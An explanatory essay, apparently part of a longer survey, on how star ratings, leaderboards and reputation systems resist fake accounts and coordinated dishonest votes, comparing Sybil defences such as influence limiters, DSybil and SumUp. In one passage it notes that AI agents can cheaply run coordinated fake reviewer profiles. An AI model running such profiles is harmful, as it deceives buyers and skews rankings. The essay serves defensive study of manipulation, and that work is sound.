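Suppose 52 of 100 voters rank three cafés A, B, C and 48 rank them B, A, C. Changing three ballots puts B ahead of A, which reverses one pair in three. Moving C off the bottom requires changing about half the ballots, because every honest voter put it last. The breakdown function is therefore about 3 percent for δ up to 1/3 and about 50 percent beyond that, a difference that a single number would hide.

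In one example with four items, Goibert and colleagues found that changing less than 5 percent of the distribution could reverse the order of more than half of the pairs. When voters are almost indifferent among all the items, a tiny change can reverse the whole ranking.

*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) relates this function to the *margin of victory*, the smallest number of votes that would change the winner. The margin of victory is easier to explain, but it covers only first place.

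Goibert and colleagues propose merging similar items into ties. In their experiments, this made the result harder to shift than the Kemeny median without making it less accurate. But part of the improvement comes from how they measure damage. Their distance is zero when an attack only breaks a tie, even though moving from joint first to sole first may be all a seller wanted.

### What a published ranking should report

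Arena now publishes a *rank spread* beside each model's rank, running from the model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limits are above the model's lower limit. In the September 2026 ranking, the leader's interval ran from 1502 to 1512 and the runner-up's from 1501 to 1509. These intervals overlap, so the two models were tied.

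Confidence intervals cover only random error, not the effect of dishonest votes. If a model is evenly matched with its opponents and 1 percent of the votes in its battles are false votes in its favour, its score rises by about 3.5 points, whether it has ten thousand votes or ten million. At 5 percent, the rise is about 17 points. With enough votes, a ranking could therefore have narrow intervals and no ties even though a small group of dishonest voters decided the order.

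In some rankings that use confidence intervals to allow ties, Huang and colleagues also found that removing a few votes made the sole leader share first place. They recommend running their check, which takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes, before publishing a ranking.

A ranking should therefore show ties by default and state roughly how many added votes would reverse the order of each pair of neighbours. This would show attackers how many votes they need, but a determined attacker can already estimate that from the scores, vote counts and ranking code that Arena publishes. Readers would also need to know how many people cast the votes. Arena's *FAQ* invites visitors to vote as often as they like, so the 157 votes that would have closed the gap in September could all come from one person unless a filter blocks them.

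## Why do guarantees stated as a share fail when identities are cheap?

On a site where anyone can open an account in a minute, the attacker chooses the dishonest share ε, which nearly every bound so far takes as a fixed property of the site.

### The price of a share

An attacker facing n honest raters needs nε/(1 − ε) fake accounts to reach a dishonest share of ε. The total cost of those accounts, their number multiplied by the price of each, protects the score. The table uses two illustrative prices: 10 cents for an account that needs only an email address, and $100 for a night's stay on a site that accepts reviews only from paying guests.

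| Honest ratings | Dishonest share ε | Fake accounts needed | Cost at 10 cents each | Cost at $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 3 | $0.30 | $300 |
| 20 | 50% | 20 | $2 | $2,000 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,112 | $111 | $111,200 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

At ten cents an account, a competitor can bring a hotel with 20 honest ratings to the one-half barrier for two dollars.

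A better aggregate makes an attack more expensive, but only by a limited factor. Suppose one rule fails when 10 percent of raters are dishonest and another fails at 50 percent. With n honest raters, switching to the second rule raises the number of fake accounts needed from n/9 to n, so the attack costs nine times as much. Requiring a paid stay instead of an email address makes the attack cost a thousand times as much.

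The attacker can also reuse cheap accounts. A ring that buys 20 accounts for a total of two dollars and uses them all for each of fifty hotels pays four cents per hotel. It can't spread the cost of paid stays this way, because each hotel requires its own bookings.

### One percent of the site, 83 percent of the café

Individual items can be exposed even on a site where fake accounts are rare. Suppose 100 of a site's 10,000 accounts are fake and all 100 rate a café that has 20 honest ratings. The dishonest share is 1 percent across the site but 100/120, or 83 percent, among the café's raters. If the honest raters all gave four stars and the fake accounts all give one, the mean falls from 4.0 to 1.5 and the median from 4 to 1. An operator who put the site-wide share, ε = 0.01, into the bound for the plain mean would expect a shift of at most 0.04 stars.

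The same 100 accounts can then rate other cafés. If the site lists 5,000 cafés with 20 honest ratings each, its honest users have posted about ten ratings apiece. A limit of ten ratings per account would leave the ring with 1,000 ratings, enough to match the number of honest ratings at 50 cafés. That is 1 percent of the cafés, which is in line with the ring's share of accounts, though the ring can still choose which 50 to target.

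But a limit on ratings per account is effective only when identities have a cost, as Prost (2026) points out about rate limits in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*. Matching the honest raters at all 5,000 cafés would take 100,000 fake ratings, or 10,000 accounts at ten ratings each. At ten cents an account, that would cost $1,000.

### What fake reputations cost

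In some markets the price is far below ten cents. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies x402, a protocol that lets software agents pay for online services. It counts 66 million payments from about 163,000 buyers between March and August 2026, with a median payment of one cent. It cites an estimate that manipulating a median score in such markets can cost as little as $0.0027.

Payment records alone don't prevent this. Suppose a marketplace ranks services by how many different buyers have paid them. A provider can open a thousand wallets and pay itself from each one. The money comes back, so the provider loses only the transaction fees. A stricter rule might count only buyers who also use one of the reader's existing suppliers, but each fake buyer could qualify by making one tiny payment to such a supplier.

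Ramji and colleagues therefore tested ratings that depend on how much money buyers spend at suppliers the reader already uses, because an attacker can't get that money back. In simulations covering 813 buyers, manipulating the most accurate of these ratings cost about 20 percent of what those buyers spent, compared with 0.9 percent for the rule that counts shared customers. An attacker who expects to gain more than that 20 percent would still profit.

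Fake reviews of ordinary goods can cost more because many involve real people. In *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, Osborne (2026) describes sellers who recruit reviewers through platforms such as Facebook and reward five-star reviews with free products or commissions. Specialised websites run similar operations using people or bots. If a product costs its seller $8, matching 20 honest reviews by giving away products costs about $160, which the seller might easily recover from extra sales.

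Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has launched several investigations into some of the largest companies involved. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a business interest in leaving fake reviews up, but has made no finding against it. Osborne reports that review brokers have found sophisticated ways to avoid detection, so the number of fake reviews a platform catches is only a lower limit on the number it has. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI agents can now run coordinated fake profiles cheaply.

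### Telling people apart

An obvious remedy, counting people instead of accounts, is difficult for reasons Douceur explains in *The Sybil Attack*. In a *Sybil attack*, a single party acts through many identities. Douceur considers a network of computers with no central authority, where each machine's only information about the others comes from the messages they send.

Two machines can show a third that they are distinct only by doing something one machine could not do alone. The third machine might send every account a different puzzle that takes a phone one minute to solve, and accept the accounts that answer in time. But an attacker with 1,000 times a phone's computing power can answer for 1,000 accounts. A harder puzzle would shut out honest people with phones before it stopped the attacker.

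The tests also have to happen at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can solve one puzzle, open an account and then use the same computer for the next one, without limit. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can give each account a large block of random data to store and keep asking for pieces of it. However, this requires honest users to give up most of their disk space.

A system could require q existing accounts to vouch for each newcomer, but an attacker who obtains q accounts can then admit any number of others. Even an attacker with a single ordinary computer can get many identities accepted if honest accounts test newcomers at different times. With 10,000 honest accounts and q = 100, he can present a different identity to each of 100 groups of 100 accounts and end up with 100 accepted accounts.

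Douceur draws a consequence for any guarantee stated as a share. If each dishonest party can hold g identities, a system that tolerates a share φ of dishonest identities tolerates a share of only about φ/g of dishonest parties. With φ = 10 percent and g = 10, that is 1 percent. (The formula is too pessimistic for large φ, because the extra identities also raise the total. At φ = 50 percent and g = 10, the exact answer is 9.1 percent, not 5.)

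Without an authority to certify identities, a network can keep out fake ones only if participants have nearly equal resources, everyone runs the tests at the same time, and more participants vouch for each newcomer than there are attackers in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for any large network.

A rating site's operator is an authority, so the result doesn't rule out counting people there. But operators often leave this work to someone else, as Tournesol does when it bases voting rights on contributors' email domains. Douceur warns that this kind of protection can disappear when the other party changes its practices for unrelated reasons. If a trusted email provider made accounts easier to open, faking votes on Tournesol would become easier too, even if Tournesol changed nothing.

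### The cost of distrusting newcomers

A site that can't stop people from opening new accounts can still trust new accounts less. Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculate how much this disadvantages honest newcomers in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*.

In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs every round. Two people who cooperate gain 1 each. Someone who cheats a cooperative partner gains 2 while the partner loses 1, and two people who cheat each other gain nothing. After each round, some people leave for good and new ones replace them. If nobody can change names, people can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and almost everyone cooperates. If people can change names freely, a cheater can gain 2 instead of 1 and return in the next round as a newcomer.

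To remove that temptation, the loss from being new has to be about as large as the gain from cheating. Friedman and Resnick describe a convention called *paying your dues*, in which established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it. If a tenth of the population changes each round, then by their formula, established members must do this in about 58 percent of their meetings with newcomers. Total gains are then 5.3 percent lower than under full cooperation, or 11.1 percent lower if a fifth of the population changes each round.

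They prove that no other equilibrium does noticeably better when the population is large and people occasionally make mistakes. The gap between newcomers and established members has to exist, and the least wasteful way to create it is to transfer gains from one to the other. (Without mistakes, everyone could agree to stop cooperating for ever after a single offence. In a large population, that arrangement would collapse as soon as somebody pressed the wrong key.)

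A rating site can do the equivalent by giving new accounts less weight. Suppose a new account has a fifth of the usual weight. If a café's 20 honest raters are all established users, a ring needs 100 new accounts instead of 20 to match their weight. If the honest raters are all new as well, the ring still needs only 20.

An entry fee is a more direct form of dues, but the same fee matters more to some people than to others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, participants stay for ten rounds on average and expect to gain about 10. The wealthy ones care about money only a hundredth as much as the others. Cheating gains 1, so only a fee above 100 would deter the wealthy, and the others would refuse to pay it. A rating site has the same problem when a seller could make thousands of dollars from a better score and a diner won't pay five dollars to post a review.

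Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once. An authority checks who is asking and that they don't already have one, then signs the new pseudonym without seeing it. This is like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the letter. Other users can check the signature, but the authority can't tell from it whose pseudonym it is. This avoids the harm of distrusting newcomers and preserves privacy, but it depends on an authority that can tell people apart.

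### Rules that treat all accounts alike

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved a limit on rules that decide which accounts to trust from the way accounts endorse one another. They call a rule *symmetric* if it uses only the pattern of endorsements, so that swapping the accounts' names would only swap their scores. Apart from rules that rank everybody equally, no symmetric rule can guarantee that people never improve their rank by adding fake accounts.

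An attacker can defeat a guarantee stated as a share by copying the honest accounts. Suppose 1,000 honest accounts endorse one another in some pattern, and an attacker opens another 1,000 and reproduces the pattern exactly. A symmetric rule has to give each honest account and its copy the same score, so the attacker's copy of the top-ranked account ties for first place without an endorsement from a single honest person. The counterpart for star ratings is the one-half barrier. Smaller attacks can also work, and Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem that holds even if the attacker may add only one account.

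PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, shows how much one extra identity can achieve. It scores each page by how often a reader would land there by following links at random and sometimes jumping to a random page. A page's owner can set up a partner page and have the two link only to each other, which keeps bringing the reader back. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008) note in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* that this trick can often triple or quadruple a page's score.

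One proposal is to score a page by the probability that a reader following links reaches it before the first jump. A page's own links then don't affect its score. But if the reader is equally likely to start on any page, an attacker can still raise a target's score by owning most of the pages. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 pages are fake and link only to the target. The reader starts on a fake page 90 percent of the time and, at a typical setting, follows a link instead of jumping 85 percent of the time. The target's score is therefore at least 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77 out of 1. If the reader starts only on pages the operator already trusts, the fake pages gain the attacker nothing.

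Choosing trusted starting points breaks the symmetry, so Cheng and Friedman's theorem no longer applies. Loiseau lists two asymmetric rules under which fake accounts can't raise an account's score. The first measures how much trust can flow to an account from a chosen starting point, though fake accounts may still improve the account's rank. The second, PathRank, prevents them from improving its rank as well. However, someone has to choose the starting point, and an honest account gets no credit if no chain of endorsements connects the starting point to it.

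The theorem also sets a very demanding standard, as Hopcroft and Sheldon point out, because a rule fails if anyone can ever gain a single place. An operator may accept a rule that lets fake accounts gain a little, as long as the rule limits how much.

### Where a limit on the share still helps

A bound stated in terms of ε remains useful when something outside the theorem limits ε. Identity checks can do this if they work, because ε is then a share of people, which nobody can raise by opening more accounts. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certification relies on an authority giving each party exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this. If each dishonest person can pass the check three times and each honest person has one account, a median that fails when half the accounts are dishonest will fail when a quarter of the people are.

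Even with a perfect identity check, 100 real people can coordinate their ratings of one café, and sellers can pay for five-star ratings from real customers who have one account each and have bought the product. Software agents add another difficulty because one person may have good reasons to run many of them. Ramji and colleagues observe that standards for human identity work poorly for such agents. Checking identity therefore supports a bound on the share of *people* across a site who are dishonest, but the operator still needs evidence about who rates each item and who pays them.

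Random sampling keeps a ring from concentrating its fake accounts on one item. If the operator asks 100 of the site's 10,000 accounts, chosen at random, to judge an item, and 100 of the 10,000 are fake, the sample will contain one fake account on average. The chance of ten or more is less than one in ten million. To make up half of a typical sample, a ring would need as many accounts as all the site's honest users have, about 10,000, instead of just enough to match the 20 people who reviewed one café.

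That protection weakens if honest people ignore the request. Suppose the operator invites 2,000 accounts, of which 20 are fake. If all the fake accounts answer but only 5 percent of the honest ones do, there are 20 dishonest answers and 99 honest ones, so ε is 17 percent instead of 1 percent. At that response rate, about 500 fake accounts are enough to raise ε to one half. Sampling also suits some items better than others. A site can show a random user a short video or two AI answers, but it can't send one to a hotel in Sydney. If it samples only from the hotel's past guests, the hotel can add friends to that group by booking rooms for them.

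Closed membership, as on a jury or a panel of inspectors, stops an attacker from adding raters, so the attacker has to replace honest ratings by corrupting existing members. Reaching a share ε of n members takes nε bribes. Controlling half of a 20-member panel therefore takes ten bribes, while an open site with 20 honest raters would take 20 new accounts. The panel is safer if a bribe costs more than two accounts, which it usually will when accounts cost ten cents, though perhaps not if every member has a stake in the result.

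A closed panel can judge only a limited number of items, and readers have to trust whoever chose its members. Ramji and colleagues raise both objections to marketplaces that vet every provider, and their data included about 50,000 providers on x402 alone. Letting members admit new members would ease the workload, but Douceur's argument about vouching would then apply. If three recommendations are enough to join, three dishonest members can admit as many accounts as they like.

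## What can be guaranteed without a limit on the share of fake identities?

Someone who can open accounts without limit can make ε as large as they like, but the operator can still limit what each account does. If no account can ever add more than 0.001 to the total error in a reader's predictions, 10,000 fake accounts can add at most 10, however many honest raters the site has. At ten cents an account, that much damage costs at least $1,000. The aim is then to limit the total damage, or the damage per identity, rather than to keep every score accurate at a given ε.

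The regularised median already limits each rater's effect on each item to L. But this limit doesn't rise as a rater builds a good record, so a critic with a thousand good reviews can have no more influence on an item than a new account. The limit also applies to each item separately, so every account in a dishonest ring can use its full L again on each one.

### Influence that raters have to earn

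Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a method called the *influence limiter*, which keeps a balance for each rater. It works for one reader at a time:

1. Give each new rater a balance of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts to guard against and c is the total damage they may do.
2. When a rater scores an item, let the score move the reader's prediction only so far that, at worst, the extra error equals the rater's balance.
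3. When the reader later rates the item, check whether the rater's change brought the prediction closer to the reader's verdict. Add any improvement to the balance and subtract any damage.

For example, let 1 mean that the reader likes a film and 0 that they don't, and measure error as the distance from the prediction to the verdict. The current prediction is 0.5, and a rater with a balance of 0.1 recommends the film. The prediction can rise only to 0.6. If the reader likes the film, the error has fallen by 0.1 and the balance doubles to 0.2. If not, the balance drops to zero. (A gentler version could let raters risk only part of their balance, so that one honest mistake doesn't wipe them out.)

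The damage an account does can therefore never exceed the good it has already done by more than c/n, and for n accounts together the limit is c. With c = 1, that is enough to make one prediction completely wrong or ten predictions wrong by 0.1 each. The limit holds however many raters are honest. The method also gives raters no reason to exaggerate, because they gain the most influence by making the predictions accurate.

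The limit applies to net damage, though. A ring can earn credit by rating fifty films honestly, then use it all on the one it was paid to promote. It can do this to every reader at once, since the limit applies separately to each reader's predictions. The method also measures only a rating's immediate effect. Resnick and Sami warn that an attacker who knows the recommender's algorithm could post ratings that do little harm now but distort predictions after other people's ratings arrive.

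### What newcomers lose

A smaller starting balance reduces the damage each fake account can do, but honest newcomers take longer to become useful. In the film example, a rater who is always right doubles their balance with each rating, so this takes about log₂(n/c) ratings.

| Fake accounts to guard against (c = 1) | Starting balance | Correct ratings before full influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | about 10 |
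| 1 million | 0.000001 | about 20 |
| 1 billion | 0.000000001 | about 30 |

Guarding against a thousand times as many accounts means losing only ten more ratings from each honest rater. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from an honest rater is at most of order log(n/c), and that any method with the same guarantee must lose at least that much in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

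Random guessing shows why some loss is unavoidable. If 1,000 fake accounts rate ten films by coin toss, about one of them will get all ten right and look exactly like a perfect honest rater. With a million accounts, one will probably get 20 out of 20 right. A system can't safely give a rater much influence until that rater has made more correct ratings than luck can explain. If the number of fake accounts has no limit, no track record is long enough to rule out luck, so a robust recommender has to ignore everyone.

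Ten ratings can be hard to reach, because a rating counts only if the reader has rated the same item. Many people who review restaurants never post ten reviews, let alone ten of places that a particular reader has visited.

### Rewarding only the votes that helped

Yu, Shi and colleagues, in *DSybil*, also build trust from the reader's feedback, but they limit the number of bad recommendations a reader follows. Their system suits sites such as Digg, where readers voted for news stories they liked. Each story is either good or bad for a given reader, and every voter starts with zero trust. Each time the reader wants a story, the system does the following:

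1. Add up the trust of each story's voters. If any totals reach 1, recommend one of those stories. Otherwise, pick a story at random.
2. If the reader dislikes the story, halve its voters' trust.
3. If the reader likes a story picked at random, divide 0.5 units of trust among its voters who have none, then double the trust of all its voters.
4. If the reader likes a story whose total had already reached 1, change nothing.

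The last rule stops fake accounts from gaining trust by voting for stories that are already popular. Without it, a million of them could each build up a full unit of trust this way and then use it on a million bad stories, one per account. Under the rules, they gain trust only by voting for a good story that doesn't yet have enough trusted support.

Let M be the largest number of fake votes on any one story, and D the number of honest voters with the reader's taste needed to cover a good part of the good stories, say 60 percent. Yu and colleagues prove that the expected number of bad recommendations is at most of order D log M, and that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. If half the stories are good, D = 5 and no story has more than 1,000 honest votes, their formula gives at most 533 bad recommendations when M is 10,000, and at most 1,200 when M is a million times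 larger.

This doesn't contradict Resnick and Sami's impossibility result, because the damage still grows with M. DSybil tolerates an unlimited number of fake accounts over time, but only if something limits how many vote on the same story. Yu and colleagues propose a computing puzzle that takes each account one minute a week, required only after a story has an enormous number of votes. Casting ten billion votes on one story would then take about a million hijacked computers.

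D also has to be small, which depends on honest people's voting habits. In a year of Digg data, with about 497,000 users and 36,000 stories, fewer than five like-minded voters were enough to cover 60 percent of the stories, even for a reader whose taste only one user in a hundred shared. If everyone had voted equally often, at least 240 would have been needed. The method therefore relies on a few very active people, though removing the 100 most active voters made little difference. With ten billion fake votes and an average of 1,239 honest votes per story, about 12 percent of recommendations were bad. That fell to about 4 percent for a reader who had used the system for a month before the attack.

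### Learning whom to deal with

Both methods need a reader who can check the same voters many times. In a large marketplace, two people may deal with each other only once. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) gives a guarantee for this case by pooling everyone's experience.

There are N users and T rounds. Each round brings two users together, and they interact only if both agree. Each then receives a payoff between −ρ and ρ, while a refusal gives both of them zero. Christiano compares the honest users' total payoff with what they would have earned by always dealing with one another and never with anyone else. The protocol doesn't know who is honest, but it guarantees them at least that benchmark minus a loss of order

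ρ(NT²)^(1/3).

The protocol keeps a table with the probability that each pair of users should interact, starting at 1. After each round, a learning algorithm proposes a *join* value J and a *cut* value C for every pair, and the probability P becomes

(1 − J − C)P + J.

If P = 0.8, a cut of 0.1 alone lowers it to 0.72, and a join of 0.1 alone raises it to 0.82. The learning algorithm looks for groups, so one pair's bad experience also affects pairs that have never met.

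The honest users can't earn much less than the benchmark. If they did, joining all honest pairs and cutting every link between honest and dishonest users would be a clear improvement, but the learning algorithm guarantees that no fixed adjustment of this kind would have done much better than the ones it made. The same argument works for any group that follows the protocol, so the guarantee protects several groups at once, even if their tastes are incompatible.

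The loss depends on the step size h, which sets how fast the table changes, and is of order ρ(T√h + N/h). A small h slows learning, which makes the N/h term large. The T√h term grows with h, partly because the proof requires every pair to keep at least a √h chance of interacting, even if one of them is a known cheat. The two terms are equal when h = (N/T)^(2/3), which gives the formula above.

If each added user brings k more rounds, so that T = kN, the total loss is of order ρNk^(2/3). Each dishonest user therefore adds about ρk^(2/3) to the loss, ignoring constants. At k = 1,000 this is 100ρ. The step size is then 0.01, so every pair keeps at least a 10 percent chance of interacting.

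Christiano also proves that no protocol can guarantee a loss smaller than order ρ√(NT). Per dishonest user, this bound grows as k^(1/2) and is about 32ρ at k = 1,000. The proof sets every payoff by a coin toss, so protocols have nothing to learn and earn zero on average. Some group will still do well together by luck, and the benchmark includes that group's gains. Over 1,000 tosses, such gains are typically about √1,000, or 32.

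The guarantee holds even when most users are dishonest, but it may take a long time to become useful. With ρ = 1, an average payoff of 0.5 when two honest users meet, and a constant of 1, the benchmark exceeds the loss after 64 rounds per user if half the users are honest, and after a million if a tenth are. If the loss matched the rate of the lower bound, the second case would take 10,000 rounds per user. Christiano thinks the loss can probably be reduced to that rate.

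*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016), the later conference version, describes a system that needs only a constant number of interactions per user to approach the best behaviour. It also allows the quality of what users are judging to change over time.

The 2014 protocol assumes verifiable identities, meaning only that everyone can check which account sent a message, as digital signatures allow. One person can still own a thousand accounts, and each adds to the loss. If payoffs are at most a dollar, a deposit of about $100 per account would cover the loss each one can cause the others over 1,000 rounds, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too. Fake accounts can also trade among themselves to inflate T, the number of rounds. Eight times as many rounds make the permitted loss four times as large, even if honest users took no part in the extra ones.

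The protocol also needs a way to even out unequal payoffs, such as when one user bears the whole burden of a favour and the other gets the whole benefit. If users can't pay each other, Christiano requires their expected payoffs to be equal and keeps track of favours with an internal currency. This problem doesn't arise when people are choosing films or shops, because the film has no payoff of its own. But the protocol only accepts or rejects suggestions. It doesn't find the best film, and Christiano calls it far from practical.

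### Counting links instead of accounts

Creating fake accounts may take no effort, but getting an honest person to vouch for one usually takes some. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes SumUp, a system that uses this difference to limit fake votes. SumUp needs a trusted starting point, the *vote collector*, and a network of trust links between users. Cheng and Friedman's theorem doesn't apply to it because the theorem is about rules that treat all accounts alike.

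Each vote has to travel to the collector along a path of links, and each link can carry only a limited number of votes. If the limit is one vote per link, a ring of 1,000 accounts with only five links to honest users can deliver at most five votes, however many more accounts it opens, because all its paths run through those five links.

But honest votes get stuck too. If each link carries only one vote, a collector with ten links can receive at most ten votes. SumUp therefore gives more capacity to links near the collector. The collector hands out roughly one ticket for each honest vote it expects. Each person who receives tickets keeps one and passes the rest outwards, and a link's capacity is one plus the number of tickets that passed along it. The tickets run out far from the collector, so each link there carries just one vote. Nobody knows the number of honest votes in advance, so SumUp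 starts with 100 tickets and keeps doubling the number as long as the votes that arrive exceed half the number of tickets.

This brings back a limit on ε, so the earlier bounds for means and medians apply to the accepted votes. If 100 honest raters give a café an average of 4.0 and the ring posts 1,000 one-star ratings, the plain mean falls to 1.27. If SumUp accepts all the honest ratings and five false ones, ε is 5/105, or 4.8 percent, and the mean falls only to 3.86.

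The limit of one fake vote per link holds only with high probability, for a well-connected network in which the ring's links are in random places. A ring's link close to the collector may carry many fake votes. When the collector reports a bad vote, SumUp penalises every link on the path to the offending account, because the ring could replace a penalised account with a new one. Links that are penalised repeatedly lose capacity and eventually disappear. This sometimes removes an honest user's only path, so SumUp slowly restores links. It doesn't reward good votes, so, unlike with the influence limiter, a ring can't earn extra capacity by voting honestly on things it doesn't care about.

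In tests on the social networks of YouTube and Flickr, with 100 simulated links to attackers, SumUp kept fake votes to about one per link on average. It collected more than 90 percent of honest votes when fewer than 1 percent of honest users voted. On real votes from Digg, it flagged hundreds of popular articles as suspicious. Tran and colleagues checked a sample of these by hand and judged that at least half showed strong evidence of fake voting.

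Yu and colleagues object that even one fake vote per link can be too many. Suppose a site has a million honest users with ten links each, and 1 percent of them vote on an item, which makes 10,000 honest votes. An attacker who takes over 0.1 percent of the accounts gets 1,000 accounts with 10,000 links, and can cast 10,000 fake votes to match the honest ones. The café faced the same problem, but from new accounts rather than from links taken over from real users.

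### Taking the lowest of several signals

A site may have several signals of whether an account is trustworthy, such as how many people endorse it and the ratings it gets from known accounts. Prost studies what happens if the account's reputation is the lowest of these signals instead of their average.

Suppose an account has an endorsement score of 0.3 and a trust score of 0.6. Every 100 fake accounts raise its endorsement score by 0.2 but lower its trust score by 0.1, because trusted users can see who its new endorsers are. We ignore the cost of the fakes for now.

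| Fake accounts | Endorsements | Trust | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.3 |

The average keeps rising, but the minimum peaks at 0.5 and then falls. Prost proves a general version of this result for a model in which each kind of manipulation changes the signals linearly. Either some mix of manipulations raises *every* signal by more than it costs, or the net gain is at most the gap between the account's highest and lowest honest signals, so an account whose honest signals are all equal gains nothing. In this example, the gap is 0.3 and the attacker gains 0.2.

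If such a mix exists, taking the minimum doesn't help, and the attacker's gain grows with effort as long as the linear model holds. An attacker who could also buy trust cheaply would have such a mix. The protection therefore depends on choosing signals that conflict under manipulation, or on making fake accounts expensive. For real, nonlinear signals, Prost proves only that small manipulations don't benefit the attacker, and only if the account's weakest signals satisfy a similar condition.

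Prost's simulations of a scientific publishing network used synthetic data. When the ranking used each account's lowest signal, networks of fake identities, collusion rings and floods of generated papers lost rank once they grew beyond a small scale. But honest accounts' ranks also matched their quality less closely. For instance, a good researcher who seldom reviews other people's work is ranked by that one weak signal, and an honest account with little data may have a low signal by chance. If five independent checks each fail the lowest 5 percent of honest accounts, about 23 percent of honest accounts will fail at least one.

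Checks of this kind can also depend on the share of fake accounts, since a rule that penalises the most suspicious 5 percent of accounts can't catch a ring that makes up half of them. Prost therefore suggests adding fixed limits based on what people can do. At a typical reading speed of 238 words a minute, a 7,000-word paper takes 29 minutes, so a review submitted five minutes after the reviewer opened the paper can't be based on a full reading, however many other accounts do the same.

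### What each method needs

| Method | What it limits | What it needs | Cost to honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence limiter | Net damage to one reader's predictions, c/n per account | The reader's later ratings of the same items | Newcomers' early ratings count for little |
| DSybil | Bad recommendations to one reader, of order D log M | The reader's feedback, a few active like-minded voters, a cap on fake votes per item | Many random recommendations at first |
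| Christiano's protocol | Honest users' loss, of order ρk^(2/3) per added account | Reports of how each interaction went | Some continued dealings with cheats |
| SumUp | Fake votes per item, about one per link to an honest user | A social graph and a trusted collector | Some lost votes, especially for people with few links |
| Minimum of several signals | An account's gain from manipulation | Signals that conflict under manipulation, or costly identities | Ranks that match quality less closely |

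Someone on a video site may watch and judge twenty clips a day, so feedback is plentiful. A traveller who books three hotels a year would take more than three years to provide ten ratings, and a reviewer could gain influence with that traveller only by staying at the same hotels. SumUp needs links between users, but most hotel guests are strangers to one another. Requiring a paid stay needs neither feedback nor a social graph, though it excludes honest guests who booked elsewhere.
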